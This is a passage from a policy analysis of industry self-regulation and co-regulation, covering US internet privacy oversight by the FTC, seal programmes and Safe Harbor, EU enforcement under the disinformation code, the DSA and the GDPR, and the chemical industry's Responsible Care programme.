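Under a 2010 American law, models cannot take a large bank's capital requirement below the standard one at all, which is in one way stricter than the international floor. Regulators proposed a much tougher version of Basel III in 2023, and the banks fought it. In November 2025, regulators relaxed the leverage requirement for the largest banks, arguing that it discouraged them from holding safe government bonds. On 19 March 2026, regulators proposed a new package of changes to capital requirements for banks of every size, according to a post by the law firm Simpson Thacher on a Columbia Law School blog.

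## What happened when US internet firms policed themselves?

American internet firms began with far less supervision than the banks that calculated their own capital, which still had to satisfy a supervisor. Between 1996 and 1998 the US government made three quite different decisions about the commercial internet that people often lump together as self-regulation. None of them was principles-based oversight. The closest thing to that was an existing ban on dishonest business practices, which dated from 1938.

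### Three decisions, 1996 to 1998

In 1995 a New York judge held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for an anonymous message accusing a brokerage firm of fraud. Prodigy deleted offensive posts from its message boards, so the judge treated it like a newspaper that chooses what to print. A service that left its boards unmoderated would have been safer from such a claim. Congress reversed this in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under that law, an online service does not count as the publisher of what other people post, and it can remove material in good faith without losing that protection. The main exceptions were federal crimes and intellectual property.

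Courts read Section 230's protection broadly. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, somebody posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts joking about the attack and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisements, received a stream of abusive calls and repeatedly asked AOL to act. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that he could not sue AOL, even though it had known about the posts. Firms were effectively unregulated when it came to other people's posts, because Section 230 gives them no aim to meet and so leaves a regulator nothing to interpret.

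In July 1997 the White House published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, whose first principle was that the private sector should lead. It made the pacing argument that regulations would probably be "outmoded by the time they are finally enacted". President Clinton told agencies to encourage industry self-regulation wherever appropriate, according to the White House's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997). The law firm Wiley, Rein & Fielding (1997) reported that Ira Magaziner, the adviser in charge, described the Framework as a commitment by government not to act.

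In the Framework, the White House preferred private efforts on privacy but threatened to "reevaluate this policy" if they failed. DeMarzo and colleagues modelled self-regulation under this kind of government threat. The success of the White House's approach depended on whether firms believed the threat.

Under the Framework, officials also began work on the domain name system, which matches internet names to numerical addresses. This led to the creation in 1998 of the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California non-profit. ICANN writes rules for the companies that sell domain names and enforces them by contract. Since 1999 it has also required owners of names to accept private panels' decisions in certain trademark disputes, as the White House had suggested.

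For its first 18 years ICANN worked under agreements with the US Commerce Department, which sometimes disagreed with it. In March 2012 the department found that ICANN's bid to keep running the central address records did not meet its requirements, and accepted a new bid four months later. The government gave up this role in 2016. ICANN also has a power over firms that most industry bodies lack, because a company must accept its terms to become an accredited seller of .com names.

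| Arrangement | What it required of firms | Who could overrule them | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (1996) | Nothing about other people's posts | Nobody, in most civil claims | Non-regulation |
| Framework (1997) | Nothing binding | Nobody, though the White House threatened to step in | Self-regulation under threat |
| ICANN (1998) | Contract terms for selling domain names | ICANN, which the Commerce Department could overrule until 2016 | Close to enforced self-regulation |
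| Ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices (1938) | Honest and fair treatment of consumers | FTC and the courts | Principles-based oversight |

### What the privacy surveys counted

Privacy is the best test of the approach because the FTC measured what websites did. It assessed sites against four principles of fair information practice, which American officials first set out in 1973. A site should tell people what it collects (notice), let them refuse further uses of their data (choice), let them see and correct the data (access), and protect the data (security).

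In 1998 FTC staff examined more than 1,400 websites in six samples. The FTC reported that only 14 per cent of the 674 sites in its general sample gave any notice of what they did with personal information, and about 2 per cent had a comprehensive privacy policy. Mary Culnan, a professor at Georgetown University, ran a second survey in 1999, and FTC staff ran a third in early 2000. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) covers all three surveys.

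| Share of sites | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General sample: any statement about personal information | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| Busiest sites: any statement about personal information | 71% | 93% | 100% |
| General sample: at least something on all four principles | Not reported | 10% | 20% |

The rise from 14 to 88 per cent exaggerates the improvement. The 1998 sample represented all US commercial sites, but the 2000 sample of 335 included only sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month, which had more to lose from bad publicity. The figures for the busiest sites are more comparable, and most of those sites already posted something in 1998.

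The FTC also marked generously. A site earned credit for access if it let visitors update an email address, and for security if it made a single statement about it. Even so, only 20 per cent of the general sample and 42 per cent of the busiest sites earned credit on all four principles. Staff did not check whether sites kept their promises. Some policies contradicted themselves, and many reserved the right to change at any time.

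Private standards also lagged behind the technology, as the Framework had predicted government rules would. By 2000, other companies, mostly advertising networks, were trying to place cookies (small files that can track people from site to site) on visitors' computers at 57 per cent of sites in the general sample. Only 22 per cent of those sites mentioned it.

### The vote for a law, and the reversal

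In a 1998 report, the FTC asked Congress to protect children's data, and it later noted that Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act four months after the report. The FTC gave industry more time to regulate itself on adults' data in 1998 and again in 1999. In May 2000 the commissioners voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a general online privacy law.

The proposed law would have stated the four principles in broad, technologically neutral terms and let an agency write detailed regulations after public comment. Industry certification would have continued. This was a reasonable answer to the pacing argument, since the agency could have updated the regulations.

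Orson Swindle, one of the commissioners who voted against, called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and, in *Prepared Statement on Privacy Online* (2000), accused the majority of an unwarranted reversal. Thomas Leary, who agreed with the majority in part, warned in *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000) that more privacy notices did not necessarily mean better-informed customers, since the mere mention of privacy could mislead people into thinking their data was safe. He supported a law on disclosure but not on the other practices.

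Congress did not act, and the FTC changed course under a new chairman, Timothy Muris. Muris (2001), in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, argued that the country needed "more law enforcement, not more laws" for now. He said a 1999 law requiring banks to send notices to customers had produced "a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices". He also thought it odd to regulate websites more strictly than shops, and wanted better figures on costs now that the internet's growth was slowing. He promised to increase the FTC's privacy resources by 50 per cent and proposed a national list of people whom telemarketers could not call. The list opened in 2003.

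The bank notices were a fair warning about laws that require only disclosure, but the FTC's proposal also covered choice, access and security. Muris's evidence of industry progress was weaker, because he compared all sites in 1998, when 2 per cent had privacy notices, with only the most popular sites in 2000, when nearly all of them did.

Self-regulation faded in at least one area after the threat of legislation receded. Advertising networks founded a self-regulatory body in 2000 with about a dozen members, and within three years it had two. The dot-com crash put some networks out of business, so the weaker threat was not the only cause.

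### Seals of approval

The industry's main method of enforcement was the privacy seal, a badge that a website could display if it met a private organisation's standards. TRUSTe, the best-known seal programme, had certified more than 1,200 sites by 2000. In the FTC's general sample, only 8 per cent of sites had a seal. The 27 sites with seals did better than average, but about half still failed to cover all four principles.

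Certifiers had a reason to be lenient, because the sites paid them. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year. Benjamin Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether this affected which sites got seals, using data on about half a million sites from the company SiteAdvisor. Its software visited websites, signed up at each one with a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed any programs on offer to check for spyware.

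Of the sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4 per cent were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5 per cent of sites without one. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms. The seal was therefore a slight reason to distrust a site. Using old membership lists, he also found that TRUSTe's early members were mostly reputable and that the share of untrustworthy ones grew as it expanded.

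A competitor, BBBOnLine, did better, with three untrustworthy sites out of 287, but these numbers are too small to prove that sites with its seal were more trustworthy than uncertified ones. BBBOnLine examined applicants more thoroughly, which made it slow, and it later closed its privacy programme to new members. A strict certifier can struggle to find customers when a more lenient one sells a similar seal.

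Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and junk mail and spyware are not the same as breaches of a privacy policy. TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of the study that 12 per cent of applicants failed to get a seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. It added that one of the four bad sites he had named was on its list by mistake. These are fair points, but Edelman also examined TRUSTe's own complaint records. TRUSTe had concluded that none of the 3,416 user complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

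In 2014 the FTC charged TRUSTe with deceiving consumers by claiming to recheck every certified company each year. It had missed more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000, less than $200 for each missed check. Its chief executive said that the missed checks were under 10 per cent of the total and that most of the companies affected were reviewed every other year (Privacy Laws & Business, *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC*, 2014).

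TRUSTe's conduct was close to van Koten's model of an industry body that secretly cuts its checking. The FTC eventually acted against TRUSTe for missing checks it had promised to do, but the lapses had gone on for years and the penalty was small.

### Safe Harbor

A 1995 European law restricted the transfer of personal data to countries without adequate privacy protection, and the European Commission considered the United States one of them. In 2000 the two sides agreed on a compromise called Safe Harbor. An American company could receive Europeans' data if it promised to follow seven privacy principles and certified every year to the Commerce Department that it was doing so. Officials did not check the company first, but the FTC could treat a broken promise as deception.

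In October 2008, Galexia, an Australian consultancy, went through the whole Safe Harbor membership list. *The US Safe Harbor* (Connolly, 2008) reported that the list had 1,597 entries but only 1,109 current members. Connolly tested members against only one of the seven principles, which required them to offer an independent way to settle complaints and to explain it to the public.

- Only 348 companies passed, and only 54 of those had promised to protect all kinds of data.
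- Some had no public privacy policy, or one that did not mention Safe Harbor.
- Others sent complainants to commercial arbitrators. One service charged at least $120 an hour for a minimum of four hours, plus a $950 fee, so a complaint cost at least $1,430 before anyone divided the bill.
- Another 206 companies claimed on their websites to be members when they were not, and 36 of them had private certification saying that they were.

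Connolly read the companies' websites and not their databases, so the audit could not show how the companies handled data. But customers could not complain without knowing where to send a complaint. The Commerce Department had claimed the year before that Europeans regarded Safe Harbor as a "Gold Standard".

Galexia (2010) noted that the FTC then took action against six companies for falsely claiming membership. Its follow-up, Galexia (2013), found some improvement but still a high level of false claims.

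Safe Harbor ended in October 2015, though not mainly because of these failures. After Edward Snowden revealed how much data American intelligence agencies collected, the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems challenged Facebook's transfers of personal data from Ireland to the United States. The European Court of Justice struck down the Commission's approval of Safe Harbor because American security agencies could override the principles and Europeans had no effective legal remedy. The court said self-certification could be reliable, but only with effective means of detecting and punishing violations.

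### How the FTC built privacy law from a broad ban

Meanwhile, the FTC had been defining the ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices more precisely. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury.

The FTC typically investigates a company, drafts a complaint and offers to settle. The company usually admits nothing but accepts an order, often lasting 20 years, that sets rules for its future conduct. The FTC publishes the complaint and the order, and other companies' lawyers study them for hints about what the agency will object to next. Solove and Hartzog found that nearly all of the FTC's privacy cases since the late 1990s had ended in settlements, with almost no court judgments. They still called this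 body of settlements the "broadest and most influential regulating force" on information privacy in the United States.

The FTC's earliest cases concerned broken promises. In 1999, GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, settled charges that it had misrepresented why it collected people's information. Persuading firms to publish voluntary privacy policies therefore informed customers and also gave the FTC promises it could enforce.

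Later cases went further:

- In 2004 Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, settled charges that it had rewritten its privacy policy and applied the weaker terms to data it had already collected.
- In 2005 the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club settled a case over poor protection of customers' card details, though the FTC did not accuse it of breaking any promise.
- In 2009 Sears settled over software that tracked customers' online activity. It had disclosed the full extent of the tracking, but only deep in a licence agreement.

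By this stage, firms did not have the final say on any of the conditions under which oversight collapses into self-regulation. They still wrote their own policies, but the FTC could reject a firm's claim that it had complied, and the Gateway case limited how far firms could loosen old commitments. The privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan studied, who gained influence in their companies under this vague law, were responding partly to these cases.

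Enforcing companies' own privacy promises leaves serious gaps. The FTC cannot generally require a site to have a privacy policy, as it admitted in 2000, so it was harder to accuse a company of breaking its word if it had promised little. Companies were usually fined only after they broke an existing order, with civil penalties of up to $16,000 per violation in 2014. Since a first offence was unlikely to bring a fine, a firm's main reasons to spend money on protecting data were the fear of bad publicity and of 20 years under an FTC order.

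The FTC also makes law through settlements because it has few alternatives. Congress added so many procedural hurdles in 1980 that the agency abandoned its general power to write consumer protection rules, according to Szoka (2014). *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC “Common Law” of Data Security* argues that more than 50 settlements are not common law, the law that judges build up case by case, and that litigation would probably have produced different standards. A company may settle because fighting is expensive, even if a judge would have agreed with it.

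Two appeals courts have since ruled on the method, with mixed results. In 2015 one rejected the hotel group Wyndham's argument that it could not have known what level of data security the FTC expected. The court thought the FTC's published complaints could have helped the company, although it agreed that the settlement orders were of little use as a guide. In 2018 another court threw out an order telling LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a "reasonable" security programme, because no judge could tell what would violate it. Under these rulings, the FTC can rely on a broad principle to bring a case against a firm, but an order that carries fines has to be more precise.

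### The Facebook orders

Facebook is the most prominent case in which the FTC used its full method, including the penalties for a repeat offence. In 2009 the company changed its site and made public some information that users had marked as private, such as their friend lists. A settlement that became final in 2012 imposed no fine but required Facebook to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices, get users' consent before overriding their settings, and have an outside assessor review its privacy programme every two years for 20 years.

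In 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz. Most of them had never taken the quiz but were friends of someone who had. Facebook had known about the leak since December 2015, yet its outside assessor, the accounting firm PwC, found its privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017. Like the auditors of seal programmes, PwC was paid by the company it assessed.

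The FTC (2019) announced in July 2019 that Facebook had agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the 2012 order and to change how it was run. According to Hunton's *FTC Announces Record-Breaking Facebook Settlement Order* (2019), the penalty was nearly 20 times the largest previous one for a privacy or data security violation, and a new independent privacy committee of the board ended Mark Zuckerberg's sole control over privacy decisions.

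The commissioners again split 3–2. Rohit Chopra, who voted against, objected to special treatment for the company's executives. Matyus (2019), in *Facebook to pay a historic penalty in final settlement with FTC*, calculated that the penalty was 9 per cent of the company's 2018 revenue. The campaign group Consumer Reports (2019) said that it would make no real difference and that Congress should give the FTC more authority and money. In 2023 the FTC accused Facebook's parent company, Meta, of breaching the new order too, so even a record fine may not have solved the problem.

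### Did the approach help the internet grow?

Supporters credit the approach mainly with growth. In 1997 the White House predicted tens of billions of dollars in online commerce by the turn of the century, and estimates of online retail sales in 1999 ranged from $20 billion to $33 billion. Spending on internet advertising rose from $267 million in 1996 to $4.6 billion in 1999. But there is no comparison group to show whether the policy caused this growth, and the figures cover a stock market bubble. Growth slowed after 2000 although the policy had not changed.

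The case is strongest for Section 230, because it is easy to see how the law helps. Suppose a site hosts a million restaurant reviews, one in 10,000 leads to a libel claim, and each claim costs $50,000 to defend. Without Section 230, the site would face $5 million in legal costs even if it won every case, so it would probably delete any review that a restaurant complained about. European law protects a host only until it learns of illegal material, and no European company has built a review or social media business on the scale of the largest American ones. That is weak evidence, since American firms also had a bigger single market and more venture capital. Section 230 also left people like Zeran with no practical remedy.

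The best evidence on privacy comes from places that passed laws. The economists Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker found in 2011 that banner advertisements became about 65 per cent less effective at changing people's stated intention to buy after European countries restricted online tracking. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues later found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after Europe's general data protection law took effect in 2018, and that the number of new apps fell by half. So the light American approach probably helped advertisers and small developers. However, the FTC cited an estimate in 2000 that privacy worries had cost online shops up to $2.8 billion in sales the year before, though estimates of purchases that people did not make are unreliable.

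Evidence that Section 230 helped growth doesn't show that privacy seals did. Congress could have kept Section 230's protection for firms that host other people's posts and still passed the FTC's proposed privacy law, because the privacy law concerned what companies do with users' data, not what users write. Congress did roughly this for children in 1998, with a law that sets fixed requirements, including parental consent, and lets industry bodies run programmes that the FTC has approved. But many sites found it cheaper to ban children under 13 than to ask their parents, and many children lied about their age to get around the ban.

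## Did European codes of conduct do better?

In 1997 the White House threatened to step in if internet firms failed to protect privacy, but Congress never passed a general privacy law. European officials have relied more on co-regulation, in which firms sign a code and the state reserves the power to legislate or to treat the code as evidence of whether they have obeyed the law. In *But did they really?*, Mündges and Park (2024) place co-regulation between self-regulation and ordinary legislation, and see regulatory capture as its main risk because the regulator negotiates the terms with the firms.

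The EU's code on disinformation is a useful test. It started in 2018 with no law behind it and gained legal backing in 2025.

### A code with no law behind it

Most false statements are legal, so a government that wrote detailed rules about them would be telling platforms which lawful speech to suppress. In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, instead persuaded Facebook, Google, Twitter and several advertising bodies to sign a voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation. The signatories promised to close fake accounts, label political advertisements and stop people from profiting from disinformation. The Commission said it might propose a law if the results were poor.

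Despite its name, the code did not explain how to meet a legal duty, because none existed. The European Court of Auditors (2021) pointed out that the EU had no legal framework on disinformation apart from its general protection of free expression.

Each company also chose what to count. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Google reported blocking or removing 82.5 million Covid-related advertisements in eight months, while Twitter reported finding no promoted tweets that contained misinformation. Without a baseline, nobody could tell whether Google's figure reflected strict policing or a large problem, and the Commission could not verify the figure. The signatories never produced their promised joint annual review. The auditors concluded that nobody was holding the platforms accountable.

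### What the signatories reported

The European Commission (2021) issued guidance on strengthening the code, and the signatories agreed a new version in June 2022. It had 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures. Large platforms had to report every six months on a standard template, with figures for individual countries. Media regulators drafted the template in consultation with the signatories.

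Mündges and Park led a team that graded the first reports, which ran to 859 pages, from 1 (poor) to 3 (good).

| Company | Measures with missing or incomplete descriptions | Measures with missing or unsuitable data | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 44% | 53% | 2.1 |
| Meta | 52% | 65% | 2.0 |
| TikTok | 43% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Microsoft | 54% | 59% | 1.9 |
| Twitter | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

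Some answers had little to do with the question. When Instagram was asked how it helped users think critically about what they read, it described a campaign to teach young people about privacy settings and screen time. Twitter left many sections empty. It withdrew from the code in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought it, and faced no penalty for leaving.

The European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, reviewed reports from the first half of 2024. Its review, *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025), rated four companies on eight commitments each. Of the 32 ratings, 4 were high, 16 partial and 12 low. Microsoft was rated low on all eight commitments, though its services may carry less risk than those of the other companies.

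Botan and Meyer also surveyed 91 experts about how useful the companies' efforts were. The experts rated TikTok's support for research poor and Meta's excellent, although TikTok had received a high rating for its reporting on researchers' access to data and Meta only a partial one. The survey and the reporting ratings measured slightly different things, but the gap between them is a reason not to judge a platform by its reports. Neither study measured whether users saw less disinformation.

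### Turning the code into a legal benchmark

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022, allows the Commission to endorse a voluntary code as a way for the largest platforms to meet their legal duties. The code's signatories applied for this endorsement in October 2024, and the Commission and a board of national regulators agreed in February 2025.

| Date | Change | Legal effect |
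|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | First code | None; the Commission could criticise signatories or propose a law |
| June 2022 | Second code, with standard reports | Still none |
| August 2023 | DSA duties start to apply to the largest platforms | Platforms must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, whether or not they have signed the code |
| July 2025 | The 2022 code becomes a DSA code of conduct | Signing remains voluntary, but the code becomes a benchmark for compliance and part of a yearly audit |

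According to the European Commission, full adherence to the code may now count as an appropriate way to reduce risk, but it does not guarantee that a platform has complied with the Act. If a platform refuses to take part without explanation, the Commission may hold that against it. Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part* reported that the major platforms took part, with the notable exception of X, formerly Twitter.

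Each signatory chooses which parts of the code to accept, and some loosened their commitments in January 2025, just before the endorsement. Google Search, YouTube and LinkedIn dropped the commitments on working with fact-checkers, which LinkedIn called disproportionate to its risks. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) also reports that TikTok made its commitment conditional on other platforms' participation. The withdrawals are undisputed, though the network's members have an interest here because platforms pay some of them for fact-checking.

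An auditor now checks each platform against the commitments it has accepted, so dropping a commitment makes the audit easier to pass. But the platform still has a general duty to reduce risk. The Commission could find that a platform had kept its chosen commitments and still done too little, as the FSA could under its Principles in the payment protection insurance case. It has not yet made such a finding over disinformation, and none of its first three fines concerned the code.

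### Platforms assess their own risks

The DSA's strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Their operators must assess the "systemic risks" their services create, both every year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The main categories are illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections, public debate or public security, and harm to public health, children or people's wellbeing. Operators must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce those risks.

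This is management-based regulation that requires companies to achieve something as well as to plan, but it leaves the details very open. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that the Act lists kinds of systemic risk but never gives a single definition. The company decides how to measure the risk and proposes the remedy.

Several outsiders can check its work:

- An independent auditor reviews the platform every year. If the result isn't positive, the company must correct the problems or explain why it hasn't. The company chooses and pays the auditor, as Facebook did with PwC.
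- Researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request internal data on systemic risks since October 2025.
- The Commission can demand documents and explanations of algorithms, and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The platforms pay a yearly fee towards the cost of supervision.

A company can also avoid a fine by offering changes that the Commission makes legally binding. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people in France and Spain for watching videos, because TikTok had not assessed the risks before launching it. The Commission said it planned to suspend the rewards, and TikTok suspended them itself within two days. By August TikTok had made a binding promise to withdraw them from the EU permanently.

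### The first fines

Most cases have taken far longer. By 6 November 2026, according to its enforcement log, the European Commission had opened formal proceedings over 12 of the 28 designated services still subject to the strictest duties, and had fined three companies.

| Company | Fine | Time from formal proceedings to fine | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, December 2025 | €120 million | 24 months | Misleading "verified" badges, a poor archive of advertisements, obstacles to researchers |
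| Temu, May 2026 | €200 million | 19 months | Inadequate assessment of the risk of illegal products |
| AliExpress, July 2026 | €550 million | 28 months | Inadequate assessment and reduction of the risk of illegal products |

*European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) describes a fine that rested on fairly specific transparency duties. The Temu case, described in *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), is better evidence about principles because the Commission rejected the company's own risk assessment. Temu had used general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site. The Commission had an independent testing organisation buy products there. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained illegal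 levels of chemicals or had parts that could choke a child. The Commission also criticised Temu for not properly assessing whether its recommendations spread illegal products.

Temu called the fine disproportionate. It was about 0.4 per cent of the 2024 revenue of Temu's parent company, PDD, against a legal maximum of 6 per cent. Temu then had to submit a plan to fix its assessments, and the Commission accepted the plan in October.

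The AliExpress case shows that binding commitments can be weak too. In June 2025 the Commission accepted commitments from the company on matters such as advertising and tracing sellers. Thirteen months later it fined AliExpress over the company's wider handling of risk. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission found the earlier commitments lacked measurable targets and outside verification. AliExpress replied that the decision ignored its "sound risk management framework". Jahangir also reports that national regulators thought parts of the plan X produced after its fine were insufficient, but that the Commission accepted it after further clarification.

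In April 2026 the Commission provisionally found that Meta's assessment of the risk to children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram was "incomplete and arbitrary". *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) cites that phrase as a sign that platforms can no longer judge their own compliance. On 3 December the Commission provisionally found that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements, and that this risk had stayed largely unchanged across the company's first four annual assessments. If that finding stands, four years of self-assessment, audited yearly for most of that time, did not fix a problem that Meta had itself identified. On the same day, Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026) reported that Meta had made binding commitments to simplify its reporting tools and give users more ways to challenge moderation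 decisions.

Enforcement also has political consequences. Chan (2025) warned in *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* that the fine could rekindle tension with Washington over free speech. Later that month the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Act, from entering the country. It is too early to say whether this pressure has softened the Commission's decisions. The larger fines that followed were against Chinese companies, but cases against Meta have continued.

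### Large fines under the data protection regulation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 law behind Safe Harbor in May 2018, has a longer record. Its broad principles include fairness and collecting no more personal data than a purpose requires. It also sets specific rules, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting most data breaches to the regulator. Firms must be able to prove that they comply, and fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. By January 2025, the law firm DLA Piper had counted about €5.9 billion in fines.

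These fines often came late. A company with its main European base in Ireland deals mainly with the Irish regulator, even if the complaint comes from Austria or Germany. On the day the GDPR took effect, noyb, a group founded by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, filed complaints about personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook had just rewritten its terms to make such advertising part of its contract with users, which, by its reading of the law, meant it no longer needed their consent.

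The Irish regulator's draft decision accepted that reading and proposed fining Meta €28 million to €36 million for explaining it badly. The board of European data protection regulators overruled the draft, and the final fines, issued in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaints, totalled €390 million. Meta then adopted a different legal justification. When the board rejected that as well, Meta offered users a choice between accepting personalised advertising and paying a subscription. The regulators' interpretation of the law prevailed, but in the meantime Meta treated users according to its own.

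Some delay comes from a lack of staff. In 2024 the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency published interviews with data protection regulators from all 27 member states, who widely reported having too few people and too little money. From April 2027, a new law will normally limit cross-border investigations to 15 months, with extensions for complex cases.

Firms built large compliance programmes. About a year after the GDPR took effect, the International Association of Privacy Professionals estimated that 500,000 organisations had registered data protection officers. Evidence about results is less encouraging. Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined consent pop-ups on 680 popular British websites in 2020 and found that only 11.8 per cent met minimal legal requirements, such as making it as easy to refuse tracking as to accept it. The legal scholar Ari Waldman has applied Edelman's theory to this kind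 of compliance, including the role of vendors that sell privacy tools.

The economist Garrett Johnson and colleagues studied more than 27,000 websites and found that sites cut their use of outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics firms, by 15 per cent in the week after the GDPR took effect. By the end of 2018 the number was back to its earlier level. France imposed the first large fine, €50 million on Google, in January 2019. Sites may also have added companies because they had found lawful ways to use them, but the timing fits the idea that a vague duty makes firms cautious only while they expect enforcement.

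The GDPR also provides for codes of conduct, with stronger controls than the disinformation code had before 2025. A public regulator must approve each code, and a body it has accredited must monitor the firms that join. In 2021 the Belgian regulator approved a code for cloud computing companies. The GDPR system is close to enforced self-regulation, though joining a code is voluntary.

### What the legal backing added

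The DSA gave the Commission the right to reject a platform's judgement and, as important, ways to obtain evidence from other sources. Temu's assessment looked weak because the Commission could compare it with failed chargers and customs records. Under the 2018 code, the Commission could only have asked Temu for a better report.

Legal backing has done less to take the first decision away from firms. Platforms still choose how to measure their risks, which remedies to try and which parts of the disinformation code to accept, and their choices stand until the Commission finishes a case. In their second annual report on systemic risks, the national regulators found that outsiders consistently identified risks that the platforms' assessments had missed. More precise requirements for these assessments, such as a minimum number of test purchases on a shopping site, would let the Commission reject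 a poor assessment without taking two years to prove its flaws.

The same process now applies to ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. The strictest duties will apply to its operator, OpenAI, four months after that date. OpenAI will choose the methods for its first risk assessment. The AI Act's separate code of practice for developers of general-purpose models also lets companies write much of the detail.

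## What has kept firm-written rules strict in other industries?

Most of the evidence from finance and the internet doesn't show what firms would have done without the rules. The European Commission could buy chargers from Temu and test them, for example, but nobody can observe what Temu would have done without the Digital Services Act. American chemical plants offer a better comparison because, since 1987, they have had to report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. Researchers can therefore compare plants whose owners promised to manage their own pollution with similar plants whose owners made no promise.

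### The chemical industry's voluntary code

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the whole industry's reputation suffered. In 1989 its American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

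Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but decided for itself by how much. Each year it graded its own progress and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. No outsider had to check the grades. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for falling short, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

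King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below what they estimated was normal for a plant of its size and type.

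Members started out dirtier than comparable non-members, and after 1990 they improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, before and after it joined or left. But few companies joined or left, so this test had little data. The safest conclusion is that the programme did not speed up its members' progress. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so the association could have pointed to its members' falling emissions as proof of success.

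Plants report their own emissions, so a member that measured more carefully in 1990 would have looked dirtier. In 2013 the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used different methods and reached a harsher conclusion, estimating that members' plants released about 16 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. Yet they also found that membership cut accidents by roughly two-thirds. An unchecked code may therefore have worked where the companies' interests were already close to the public's, since an explosion wrecks a company's own plant while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

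The programme changed after King and Lenox published their results. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King reported that the industry had also introduced third-party checks and a system for disciplining members, and that members then became more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. King has a stake in this assessment because he credits the research with helping to bring about the reforms, but it describes the same industry under stricter terms.

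### Laws that require a plan

In the 1990s, 14 American states began requiring plants to study their use of toxic chemicals and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants in these states with plants elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 plants. Those under the planning laws cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to change their production to create less waste.

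Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, report an early estimate from this research that the laws led plants to cut toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants did.

Later reviews of Bennear's results generally report that the gains had disappeared about six years after a state adopted its law. One plausible reason is that planning makes managers notice cheap improvements they had missed. Once they have made those, a duty to keep planning gives them no reason to make the expensive ones.

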